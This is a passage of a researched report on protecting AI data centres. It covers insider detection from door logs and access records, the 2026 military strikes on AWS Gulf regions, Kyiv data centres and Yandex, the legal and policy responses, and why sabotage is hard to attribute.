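| The same two signals, ignoring most visits with a repair order | 91 | 89% at best | 1% |

The last row assumes that repair orders explain 95% of the maintenance alerts and that the SIEM discards those alerts. This recovers much of the lost benefit, which is why the earlier correlation rules rely so heavily on repair orders. But the filter would also discard the alert about an insider who planted a device during a genuine repair. A better second signal is one that a repair without tampering does not trigger, such as a mismatch in the spare-parts check described earlier.

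### Searching door records for insiders

Several research groups have tried to find insiders using door records alone. *Data-Driven Model-Based Detection of Malicious Insiders via Physical Access Logs* (Cheh, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents an early version of a method that the dissertation develops and tests in full. The data were 141,357 card taps by 590 people at the railway station between June 2016 and August 2017.

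The method uses a Markov model to learn how each person normally moves around the building. The model estimates the probability of each next move from the person's current position. If a technician nearly always goes from the office to the pump room, a tap at the signalling room gets a low probability, and the system flags it. One version of the model uses only the rooms a person visits, and the other also uses the route between them. For comparison, Cheh tested a simple rule that flags anyone who enters a space for the first time.

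The log contained few known violations, so Cheh added invented ones. At 5% of the points in the test data, a simulated intruder left the cardholder's usual path and took the shortest route to a room chosen at random.

| Method | Innocent taps that raised an alarm | Malicious taps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any space new to that person | 3% | 35% |
| Model of rooms visited | 9% | 28% |
| Model of rooms and routes | 13% | 20% |

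The models detected intruders more reliably when the intruder made more moves. On a route with four taps, the version that includes routes missed 32% of the first taps but 2% of the fourth, so it would often raise an alarm before the intruder reached the target. The simple rule never caught an intruder who kept to rooms that the cardholder had visited before, and a careful insider would stay in those rooms.

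Cheh points out that the models would spare staff from inspecting more than 85% of taps. But the station logged a little over 300 taps a day, so a 13% false-alarm rate still means about 40 false alarms a day at one station. The 13% rate is 130 times the one in the calculation above, which was already too high. The simulated intruders were also probably easier to catch than real ones, because an insider with a plan would choose a target close to their normal route.

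The models worked best on people with regular habits, who made up only 29% of the staff. Maintenance workers, who go wherever something has broken, were harder to predict. The system also needed about 37 days of a person's activity before it could keep their false-alarm rate below 40%. An AI data centre has many maintenance workers and a steady flow of new contractors, so this method would probably be harder to use there than in a railway station.

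Later studies used other methods, but they provide less information about error rates. In *Security Log Analysis with Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), Aronsson and Bengtsson analysed 1,073,284 log entries collected over two and a half years from a company building with 14 doors. They trained neural networks to reproduce normal sequences of door use, because a network trained this way will reproduce an unusual sequence badly. This reduced the number of events needing human inspection by 95.6%. The system also showed whether the door, the hour or something else had made an event look odd, which would help an analyst decide quickly.

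Nobody had marked which of those events were malicious, so the 95.6% measures only how much the system ignored and can't show whether it was right to do so. A system that ignored everything would score 100%. Aronsson and Bengtsson also observe that administrators rarely look at door logs until after an incident, so even an imperfect filter may improve on current practice.

Poh and colleagues, who work mainly for the Singapore security company Certis, studied two office buildings with more than 300 doors and about 27,000 entries on a normal weekday. Their system groups employees by job and habits and gives each one a risk score based on how far they differ from their group. The security manager decides in advance how many of the highest scores to investigate each day. This keeps the workload steady, but means the system always flags someone, even when nobody has done anything wrong. Poh and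 colleagues estimate that the system cuts the time needed to find suspicious entries by 30 to 50%.

Fixed rules can flag, for example, anyone who enters after leaving the company or who taps a card more than ten times in an hour. These rules catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, but an entry on a former employee's card is easy to interpret. *Behavior-Based Anomaly Detection in Log Data of Physical Access Control Systems* (2022) reports a working demonstration that detected stolen and cloned cards. A thief using a stolen card is probably easier to detect than an insider, because the thief does not know the owner's habits.

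### How low can the false-alarm rate go?

Google has achieved much lower false-alarm rates with computer records. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo et al., 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to detect insider threats by examining who opens which documents, database tables and internal web pages. The paper notes that earlier research often reported false-alarm rates above 1%. At a large company with 10 million events a day, even a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 alerts a day. The system was designed to need no more than ten investigations a day.

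Google's Facade system compares two descriptions each time an employee opens a document. One covers the employee, including their role, team and meetings, and the other covers the people who usually open that document. A neural network turns each description into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists. If an engineer opens a file that only the finance team uses, the distance is large. Real attacks are too rare to learn from, so Google trains the network on ordinary activity and artificial mismatches between people and files.

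To reduce alarms further, Facade ignores an odd event if several similar colleagues did much the same thing at about the same time, since they probably had a shared reason. It also groups each person's odd events into a single case for an analyst. In tests that mixed simulated attacks with Google's real traffic, the false-alarm rate was below 0.01% per person per day, or fewer than ten false alarms a day for a workforce of 100,000. For single events, such as one illegitimate look at a sensitive document, the rate was as low as 0.0003%.

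At 10,000 checks a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.0003% would mean about 11 false alarms a year. A data centre is unlikely to achieve that rate with door records. Google's system learns from tens of billions of actions a year, and it can infer a lot about who has a reason to open a document from who has read it before. Door records are less informative because a few hundred people use a data hall door for all kinds of reasons. The step that ignores shared behaviour also assumes that an attacker controls only one account, so it could help two technicians working together avoid detection.

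An operator can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer events. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose matching monitoring to each person's access, from periodic checks at the lowest of five sensitivity levels to intensive monitoring at the highest. If only 200 of the 10,000 daily checks concern people who can reach the model weights, limiting alerts to those checks cuts the false alarms in the first example from 3,650 to 73 a year. An alert would then be real about 1.3% of the time, provided that the intruder is one of those people. The monitoring would miss anyone else, such as a cleaner with a borrowed card.

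## What happened when data centres were attacked in 2026, and how did governments respond?

Monitoring does little against attackers who don't mind being noticed. On Christmas morning 2020, Anthony Warner blew up a motorhome outside an AT&T building in Nashville, Tennessee, after a recorded message had warned people to leave. The blast killed Warner and damaged dozens of buildings. Fire and water disabled AT&T's generators, and when the batteries ran out, phone, internet and emergency-call services failed in parts of Tennessee, Kentucky and Alabama. The FBI concluded that Warner had acted alone and intended to die. In April 2021 it arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia and thought this would knock out about 70% of the internet. An undercover agent had sold him fake explosives, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Both men needed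 to get a bomb next to the building, whereas the states that attacked data centres in 2026 did so from across a border.

### The first 36 hours in the Gulf

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. Some of the drones hit sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. According to the American Security Project, Iranian state media said the aim was to find out whether the United States ran military and intelligence work there.

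AWS divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres, far enough from the other zones that a single accident should not affect two zones. According to *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026), all the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can pass between them quickly.

AWS told its customers about the damage through short notices on its status page. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) preserves the first notices for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves those for Bahrain. Times below are in UAE local time.

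| Time | What AWS reported |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 16:30 | Objects hit a UAE data centre and start a fire (AWS gave this time later) |
| 16:51 | AWS is investigating issues in the UAE region |
| 17:19 | A "localized power issue" affects one zone |
| 19:09 | Most services have moved to other zones, but the power is still off |
| 21:41 | "Objects" struck the data centre, and the fire department has cut the power |
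| 2 March, 09:56 | Errors appear in one zone in Bahrain |
| 10:46 | A second UAE zone is down, and customers cannot start new machines anywhere in the region |
| About 18:20 | Recovery will take at least a day |
| 3 March, 04:19 | Drones struck two UAE sites, and another landed close to a site in Bahrain |

For the first five hours, AWS's notices described what could have been an ordinary power fault. AWS took almost 36 hours to confirm that drones were responsible, perhaps because its staff did not know the cause or were waiting for permission to publish it. On the first evening, AWS advised customers to use the region's other two zones, but one of those had also failed by the next morning.

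Much of the damage was indirect. Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026) reproduces the notice confirming the drone strikes, which lists structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that the fire department shut off both the main supply and the generators. In the 2021 Strasbourg fire, firefighters had to hold back because nobody could cut the power quickly. In the UAE they could cut it, but this also removed the backup supply meant to keep the site running.

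### Which zones held, and for how long

The third UAE zone kept running, but some of its services depended on the two damaged zones. TahawulTech's *AWS says recovery ‘many hours away’ after power disruption hits ME-CENTRAL-1* reports high error rates in the region's main storage and database services, which many other services rely on. Customers whose machines were in a damaged zone could not start replacements in the surviving one. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones at once made the standard recovery plans fail, because they rely on the zones to back each other up.

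Those plans assume that zones fail independently. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is then:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

That is about once in 3,400 years. But if an enemy decides to attack a company's data centres, all three zones are in danger at once, so the calculation no longer applies.

AWS worked around some of the damage with software. Within two days customers could store new files and read them back, but many older files were unavailable until engineers repaired the buildings. On 17 March AWS was still trying to restore the second UAE zone.

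Bahrain had lost only one zone in the first attack. On 23 March the network company Alkira, an AWS customer, logged a second one failing in *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). AWS blamed nearby drone activity but did not say whether a drone had hit the site, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). By 1 April the database company MongoDB was describing its Bahrain systems as not operational in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). Network World's *Amazon Middle East datacenter suffers second drone hit* (2026) reports that another drone attack started a fire at the site that day. AWS later dated the loss of the second zone to April, at least a week after its customers noticed problems there. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main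 data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but the claim is unconfirmed.

AWS repeatedly extended its estimate of the recovery time. On 1 March it expected recovery to take hours, and on 2 March at least a day. On 30 April it expected the UAE region to take several months and suspended billing there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September it said it could not restore access to the Bahrain region, or to anything customers had kept only in the first UAE zone. AWS had exhausted every option for recovering that data, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The report also says all three UAE zones were affected, including the one that had kept running in March. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

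Status pages were an unreliable guide to the outages. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, although the region was still down. MongoDB marked its incident resolved in September while stating that the problem continued.

Most Bahrain customers avoided permanent data loss because they followed AWS's advice to move out of the region after the first strike, before the second zone failed. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that others lost data permanently.

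### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

Data centres had been attacked in wartime before the Gulf strikes. A missile destroyed the Ukrainian government's reserve data centre in Kyiv in February 2022, according to *«Скорбная Data»* from the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. But the UAE strike was the first known military action to disrupt a data centre run by a major American technology company, according to Reuters in The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

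In September 2026, Russia began systematically attacking Kyiv's data centres. RTVI and The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* describe the main strikes.

| Date | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Buildings used by Kyivstar and De Novo | No serious outage |
| 23 September | Several sites, including one with equipment of the provider UTELS | Disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households |
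| 24 September | Sites including Parkovy and the one that housed MiroHost | MiroHost's site destroyed |
| 25 September | Datagroup | Services continued from backup sites |
| 25–26 September | Cosmonova, hit twice | Data centre shut down, several television channels off air |

Russia hit Datagroup and Cosmonova data centres, both in Kyiv office buildings, within about a day of each other. Datagroup had backup sites ready and said all its services kept running, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The comparison favours backup sites, but it isn't a fair test because Cosmonova took two hits and lost the whole room.

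Anatolii Frolenkov, of the internet exchange 1-IX, told The Kyiv Independent that it would be extremely difficult to knock out internet access across Ukraine. Providers can duplicate equipment, keep spare routes and place some of their systems abroad. Many cannot afford these measures, so a strike that a large company can survive may put a small provider out of business.

Russia's defence ministry said that some of the sites served Ukraine's armed forces. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, instead links the campaign to Russia's battlefield setbacks, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Ukraine's government decided on 25 September to strengthen protection of data centres.

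### Yandex and its three supercomputers

Ukrainian drones hit three of the five large data centres of Yandex, Russia's leading AI company, in October. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* dates the attacks to 8 October at Sasovo, 9 October at Kaluga and 11 October at Vladimir. The Sasovo site occupies part of a former machine-tool factory, so it is open to dispute whether the data centre was the intended target. Fire forced Yandex to shut down the site, which Daily Sabah reports held tens of thousands of servers.

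Sasovo also housed Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its AI models. The third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir. All three date from the start of the decade and are much smaller than those at the leading American AI sites. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which Yandex would struggle to replace under Western sanctions.

Reports conflict on whether Yandex's three supercomputers survived the strikes. The science publication T-Invariant concluded that all three had been put out of action. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, and T-Invariant said this had drawn soot into the racks and caused widespread short circuits. Cleaning could take up to half a year, according to T-Invariant's account in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). On 26 October, Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после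 атак ВСУ* (2026) reported Yandex's reply that all three had survived and that it was moving them to new sites.

Yandex knows the condition of its machines best, but it also has customers and investors to reassure, so a restart would be better evidence than its word. It gave no date for one, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). Even by the company's own account, the strikes took its main training machines out of use for weeks. CNews also cites a source who told Forbes that the three supercomputers are independent of one another and can be housed in different places. A developer could not easily split one cluster of several hundred thousand linked chips between sites.

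Some of Yandex's cloud customers lost data in the strikes. By 23 October engineers had restored access to 90.47% of the affected data, and they eventually restored 97.16%. The remaining 2.84% was on damaged equipment and had no backups. Customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can still turn them off. It also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for drone attacks, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

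The same article cites a source who told the news site The Bell that Yandex could lose one data centre without critical consequences, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. Russia's digital minister said that Yandex had quickly moved its key systems to backup sites prepared in advance, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026). The preparation helped, but Yandex did not restore the main functions of its advertising service until 20 October.

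### Attacks and fears in the United States

Much less is publicly known about attacks on American sites in 2026. American Security Project wrote in June that protesters and anti-AI groups had launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, and that intelligence agencies had warned of escalation. It gave no dates, places or names, so the number and seriousness of these attacks are hard to judge. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data centre. Neither source describes an attack that put an American data centre out of service.

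The equipment the American Security Project describes stands outside the building, where a site has the least protection. Operators are now buying more protection. Bloomberg Government quotes Salute, which sells security services to data centres, as saying that enquiries have risen sharply. It also reports that some operators are building their own electrical substations.

In the 2026 annual survey by AFCOM, an association of data centre professionals, 61% of respondents placed human threats, internal or external, among their top concerns, ahead of ransomware at 58% (Kleyman, 2026, *The New Front Line*). It was the first time in ten years that human threats had ranked first.

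Others have described the figure differently when repeating it. Bloomberg Government wrote that more than half of professionals considered human threats the biggest risk, although respondents could evidently name more than one. The 61% that the American Security Project reports for physical security appears to be the same figure with a different label. The two categories differ, since a human threat may be an employee who steals a password.

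Kleyman doesn't say how many people answered the survey or how AFCOM chose them. With 300 respondents, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a three-point lead could easily be chance. Trade association members may also differ from other operators. The survey probably took place before the Gulf strikes, because Kleyman was already writing about its results on 19 March. Respondents' answers about their own actions are more useful than their rankings of threats. According to Kleyman, 84% had changed their physical security requirements in the previous one to two years, most often by adding surveillance, vetting contractors more carefully or strengthening the perimeter.

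### Why fences did not help

Chan points out that guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders on foot. The Sandia model shows why they fail against drones. A drone flying at 180 km/h crosses the 100 metres between a fence and a building in two seconds, and no barrier on the ground delays it. If guards need five minutes to respond, the limit in the draft SL5 standard, they would have to detect the drone 15 kilometres away and have a way to stop it when they arrived.

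Operators recovered best from the attacks when they had copies elsewhere. Datagroup's backup sites, AWS customers' remote backups and Yandex's backup tools all worked. Distance helped only when it put the copy beyond the attacker's reach. The zones of an AWS region lie within 100 kilometres of one another, and Iran hit two of the three in the UAE. Yandex's sites were much further apart, but Ukraine hit three of them in four days. AWS advised its Gulf customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia.

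An AI developer can follow part of this advice cheaply. A model's weights and the latest checkpoint of a training run fit on a few drives, which can be kept on another continent. But each extra copy is another target for thieves and needs as much protection as the original. Spare computing power costs far more. The American Security Project defines a fully fault-tolerant data centre as one that duplicates everything, including the AI hardware, and few developers are likely to leave a second cluster idle.

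There is less evidence that hardening works. Russia has put nets and metal barriers around some energy sites, but the oil company Rosneft concedes in a leaked document that such defences cannot guarantee protection from explosions or debris, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. Nets and barriers may still be worth having around transformers and cooling units. Walls between rooms would limit the spread of fire, smoke and water, which did much of the damage in the Gulf.

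Ukraine is moving some digital infrastructure underground, and the UAE is considering underground and blast-resistant buildings for a major AI project, which it may also spread across several sites. It is too early to know how well these measures work. Underground servers would be hard to hit, but a large AI site must still release heat into the air and bring in power, so much of its cooling plant and at least some of its electrical equipment would stay on the surface. Burying a site may therefore protect its chips and data but leave the service vulnerable to an attack on that equipment.

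Operators can also rehearse switching from one data centre to another, which Bloomberg Government reports companies have had few real opportunities to do. A rehearsal that takes two zones offline at once, and then forbids the use of the third, would be closer to what happened in the UAE than the usual test of losing one zone.

### Who has to protect data centres in the United States?

Much of the American policy debate is about whether data centres should be their own critical infrastructure sector. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 lists 16 sectors, such as energy and water, and gives each a lead federal agency. Data centres are not on the list, so responsibility for them is split among several agencies. American Security Project says that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on one. Apart from the rules for federal systems, no federal rule requires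 background checks for people with access to an AI data centre. American Security Project wants Congress to make AI data centres the 17th sector, with minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity.

A designation would give operators one place to report threats and ask for help, but it would not stop drone attacks. In most sectors, an agency also needs a separate law before it can impose binding rules. The American Security Project complains that overlapping regulations slow construction, so new rules would help only if they replaced some of the old ones.

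On 29 April 2026, experts told a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee that the government needed to do more. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued that the resilience of data centres deserved as much attention as the debate over where to build them. According to Bloomberg Government, the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new security requirements, which left the large technology companies to set their own. CISA had planned to study how a data centre failure could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown had stopped the work.

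The US government's duties are even less clear abroad, where, according to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines its obligations to privately owned, American-linked AI sites. In practice, the Gulf sites depended on the air defences of their host countries.

### Who may stop a drone?

American data centre owners have few legal ways to stop a hostile drone. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime, and jamming its radio link breaks communications law. For years only a few federal departments could legally bring drones down. The defence act for 2026, signed in December 2025, extended such powers to state and local police with federal training, but not to private owners or their guards.

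Owners can watch for drones with cameras and radar, record what they see, move staff indoors and call the police. Kleyman recommends that every site assess its exposure, including the approach paths and the roof. Equipment that picks up a drone's radio signals may break wiretapping law, so owners need a lawyer's advice before using it.

These limits matter most for the threats that American sites are likely to face, such as a small drone that films the site or drops something on a transformer. Trained police could stop some of those threats if they arrived in time. Only a military has suitable defences against the long-range attack drones that Iran, Russia and Ukraine use.

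### Britain, the European Union and Russia

Britain declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought government support during incidents but no new legal duties for owners. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require operators to manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents within 24 hours. As introduced, it covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government still described Britain as weighing new rules.

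The European Union already has binding rules in its NIS2 directive, which lists data centre services among essential sectors and requires operators to protect their systems against all hazards, including physical ones such as fire and unauthorised entry. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many missed the deadline. The directive's definition leaves out data centres that a company runs only for its own use, so an AI developer's private training site may fall outside it. A companion directive on the physical resilience of critical infrastructure exempts digital infrastructure from its main duties, because NIS2 is supposed to cover it.

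Russia has put the most pressure on owners to protect their facilities. In August 2026, President Putin signed a decree that lets the state temporarily take control of critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones. According to Antoniuk, Russian media report that the rules also affect data centres, particularly those that serve government agencies and banks. Much of the country's data centre capacity is around Moscow and St Petersburg, within reach of Ukrainian drones. The head of one hosting company expected costs to rise significantly and customers to eventually pay the increase.

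The strikes on Yandex came about six weeks later. In response, the digital ministry reportedly helped Yandex find additional sites and discussed protective measures with the defence ministry. Threatening to seize a site can make its owner buy nets and spare generators, but not air defence systems, which private owners cannot buy. Some Russian businesses are now looking at data centres in Kazakhstan instead, according to TechRadar.

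### The police who answer the call

In most countries, the first official to reach a damaged data centre will be a local police officer or firefighter. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* argues that companies discuss jobs, electricity and water with local officials before they build, but often leave out the police chief or sheriff. Even when a developer has a large security budget, the nearest police department may have only a handful of officers on duty.

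Some decisions are hard to make for the first time during an emergency. Someone has to authorise firefighters to enter a locked hall, and the Daejeon centre had kept fire inspectors out of its server rooms before its fire. Engineers want to restart damaged machines quickly, while detectives want nobody to touch them. Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centres, wants operators, police, fire services and national security agencies to agree on common procedures and then test them. The tests would include checking whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m. and how everyone will communicate if the normal systems are down.

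Police1 also warns police against treating residents who oppose a data centre as a threat. Residents have a right to object to its use of water, power and land, and police will depend on them to report strangers at the fence.

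## Why is it hard to establish who was responsible?

The first officer to reach a damaged site often cannot tell whether anyone has committed a crime. Investigators have to answer five separate questions: whether the event was an accident or an attack, what caused the damage, who carried out any attack, who ordered it, and what the attacker meant to hit. They may answer one and not the others. A bullet hole in a transformer rules out an accident, but it may never lead to the person who fired.

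### From the trace to the person who gave the order

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than as a problem that is either solvable or unsolvable. On the tactical level, analysts work out how the intruder got in and what the malware did. On the operational level, they combine these findings into a profile of the attacker, including the skill, money and inside knowledge that the operation needed. On the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why, and decide how to respond. Rid and Buchanan conclude that "attribution is what states make of it", because a government chooses how much effort to put into a case and tends to put in more when the damage is greater.

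Uncertainty compounds when each conclusion depends on the one before. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that a failure was sabotage, 80% sure who carried it out if it was, and 50% sure who ordered it if they have the right person. The chance that all three conclusions are correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%. A government that publicly blames a foreign state relies on all three. A court trying a suspected saboteur may not need to know who gave the order, but it has to be much surer of the first two conclusions.

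A hacker can work from another continent through computers rented under a false name, so analysts often identify a machine rather than a person. Someone who cuts a cable has to be at the site, and may leave fingerprints, pass a camera or carry a phone that connects to a nearby mast. Police can also arrest that person. However, physical evidence is easier to spoil than digital evidence. An analyst can copy a log exactly and send it to several laboratories, but there is only one cut cable, and rain or a repair crew may damage the evidence on it before the police arrive.

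Police who catch the person who did the damage may still not learn who paid for it, because that person may know very little. Jens Rommel, Germany's federal prosecutor, said in June that Russian intelligence increasingly appears to use helpers who are cheap, need no training and can reveal little about its structures if caught, according to onvista's *Schwierige Ermittlungen nach Brandanschlag auf Berliner Stromnetz* (2026).

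### What each kind of evidence is worth

Rules differ between countries, but judges generally want to know where a piece of evidence came from, who has handled it and whether anyone could have altered it. Lawyers call the record of who handled it the chain of custody. The periods below are typical but vary widely between sites.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts | What a court is likely to want |
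|---|---|---|---|
| Door logs | The operator, or the landlord of a rented hall | Months, sometimes years | Proof that the clock was right, and that the cardholder carried the card |
| Video | The operator, neighbours, the police | Often about a month before the system records over it | The original file, and a witness who can say where and when the camera filmed |
| Tool marks, fingerprints, shell casings | The police laboratory | Years in storage, perhaps hours outdoors | A chain of custody, and an expert who can say how often such matches are wrong |
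| Devices | The police, or a security firm that the operator hired | Memory disappears when the power goes off; storage lasts for years | A verified copy and a lawful seizure |
| Network traces | The operator, its customers, telecommunications and cloud companies | Days to a year or so | The company's own records, and something that ties an address to a person |
| Intelligence | Intelligence services | As long as the service chooses | Usually other evidence, because the service will not reveal its source |

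Someone else can use a person's access card or password, so a door log or network log is much stronger evidence when video also shows the cardholder at the rack and the camera and log clocks agree. If police ask for the video after six weeks, it has probably been deleted, so an operator that finds a planted device should save the video before trying to work out what the device does.

Intelligence may be the only evidence of who ordered an act of sabotage. An intercepted message might show a foreign officer hiring a saboteur, but the service that intercepted it may refuse to make it public, and British law keeps intercepted calls out of most criminal trials. A government can therefore be confident about who was responsible without a court testing the evidence.

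### Repairs that destroy evidence

The quickest repair often destroys the most evidence. In the bank case that Group-IB investigated, the decisive evidence was in a copy of the server's memory, and restarting the server before making that copy would have wiped it. At an AI site, staff may send a failed part back to the supplier, who repairs or scraps it.

An operator can copy a machine's memory before restarting it, photograph the rack, and store the removed part in a sealed bag with a list of everyone who handled it. Doing this for every failed chip would be impractical, but it makes more sense when something else looks wrong, such as a part that doesn't match the repair order. Spare racks help because the operator can move the work to them and leave the suspect machine alone.

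The cause of the Strasbourg fire is still unknown, as much because records from the backup power unit are missing as because of the fire damage. Firefighters and engineers cannot reasonably wait for detectives, so the best protection is to keep copies of the records in another building.

Even when the records are complete, someone has to bring them together. Police can demand a landlord's door logs and a customer's server logs, but may need a foreign government's help to get records from a cloud company abroad. An intelligence service may have a warning that it cannot share widely. Technology companies whose staff hold security clearances complain that the information they receive is thin, inconsistent or late, according to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS.

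The parties have financial reasons to prefer different answers. Many commercial insurance policies exclude acts of war, so who pays for a fire may depend on whether it was an accident, vandalism or an attack by a state. Yandex now excludes liability for drone attacks, which gives its customers an interest in the cause of every outage. CSIS suggests that the American government examine whether technology companies have a gap in their insurance for acts of war and consider acting as a backup insurer.

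### Metcalf, April 2013

Just before 1 a.m. on 16 April 2013, someone entered an underground vault near the Metcalf electricity substation, south of San Jose in California, and cut AT&T's fibre-optic cables. Minutes later, another company's cables nearby also stopped working. About half an hour after the first cut, rifle fire began to hit the substation's transformers. More than 100 rounds damaged 17 of them, which leaked cooling oil, overheated and shut down.

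Police arrived about a minute after the shooting stopped. They found a locked gate, saw nothing suspicious and left. The owner, PG&E, rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took 27 days and the damage came to more than $15 million.

The cut cables disrupted local phone and emergency-call services, which suggests that whoever planned the attack wanted to slow the response. During the attack, the telephone companies could see that their cables had failed and PG&E received alarms from the substation, but neither had all the evidence.

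Nobody disputes that the Metcalf attack was deliberate, and the method was clear by morning, but the attackers are still unidentified and nobody has been charged. The shell casings carried no fingerprints, and a camera recorded muzzle flashes and what may have been a signal from a torch, but no faces. The head of the federal energy regulator at the time called the attack terrorism, while the FBI said it had found no evidence of that. In 2015 an official at the Department of Homeland Security said there was some indication that an insider was involved.

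The suspicion of an insider probably comes from how much the attackers seemed to know. That knowledge is weak evidence of who they were, because a contractor, a former employee or a careful stranger with maps and a few free nights could have learned enough to carry out the attack.

### Anchors and cables in the Baltic

Nobody knows who fired the shots at Metcalf. In the Baltic Sea, investigators have usually identified the ship within days and then argued for years about whether its crew caused the damage deliberately.

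| Ship | Damage | Main evidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newnew Polar Bear | Gas pipeline and cables, October 2023 | A recovered anchor that matched the ship | Hong Kong dropped the case against the captain |
| Yi Peng 3 | Two data cables, November 2024 | A limited inspection on board | Sweden could not decide between accident and sabotage |
| Eagle S | One power and four data cables, December 2024 | Data recorder, radio calls, messages, worn anchor gear | Officers have asked the Supreme Court to hear their appeal |
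| Vezhen | One data cable, January 2025 | Data recorder and video of the anchor | Sweden ruled it an accident |
| Fitburg | Two data cables, December 2025 | A long drag mark and a working anchor lock | A court convicted the captain and the bosun |

Sweden investigated both the Yi Peng 3 and the Vezhen, and the results differed largely because investigators had different access to the two ships. Swedish authorities seized the Vezhen. They analysed its data recorder and found video of the anchor dropping from its bracket, according to the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025). The service blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

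The Yi Peng 3 was a Chinese ship in international waters. China let foreign investigators aboard but withheld the data recorder and the camera images, and Chinese officials sat in on the few interviews with the crew, according to The Record's *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break*. The investigators noted that the anchor gear lacked the damage they would expect if the anchor had broken loose, and that the ship had dragged the anchor for a day and a half. An expert told Lloyd's List that it was "highly implausible" for the crew not to notice. But deliberately dropping an anchor from a moving ship is dangerous for the crew, and the Swedish report left open both sabotage and an accident.

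Even a good physical match may not lead to a verdict. Finnish investigators raised an anchor from the seabed and matched it to the Newnew Polar Bear, but the captain stood trial in Hong Kong because the ship was registered there. In February, The Maritime Executive reported that China had not answered approaches from Finnish and Estonian prosecutors (*Captain Pleads Not Guilty as China Prosecutes for Baltic Cable Damage*, 2026). In November, the prosecution told the court that it could not contact several witnesses from mainland China, and dropped the case (The Straits Times, *Hong Kong drops case against Chinese sea captain over Baltic pipeline damage*). The captain had admitted two lesser safety charges but denied damaging the pipeline.

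### Eagle S and Fitburg

On 25 December 2024 the oil tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres through the Gulf of Finland. *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) sets out the prosecution's timeline. The EstLink 2 power cable failed at 12:26. At 15:20 the Finnish authorities radioed the ship, and its officers replied that both anchors were up and secured. Four data cables broke between 18:04 and 18:44. The crew raised the chain on Finnish orders at about 18:50, and the anchor came off during the lift. Investigators later found it on the seabed.

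Prosecutors had the ship's data recorder, transcripts of the radio calls, WhatsApp messages, weather reports, photographs and expert opinions. Few investigators of a data centre fire would have as much evidence. Even so, the prosecutors alleged only that the three officers knew the anchor gear was worn out and neglected their duties, not that they meant to cut the cables or had acted on anyone's orders. The officers said they had attributed the loss of speed to engine trouble and weather, and had replied in good faith about the anchors.

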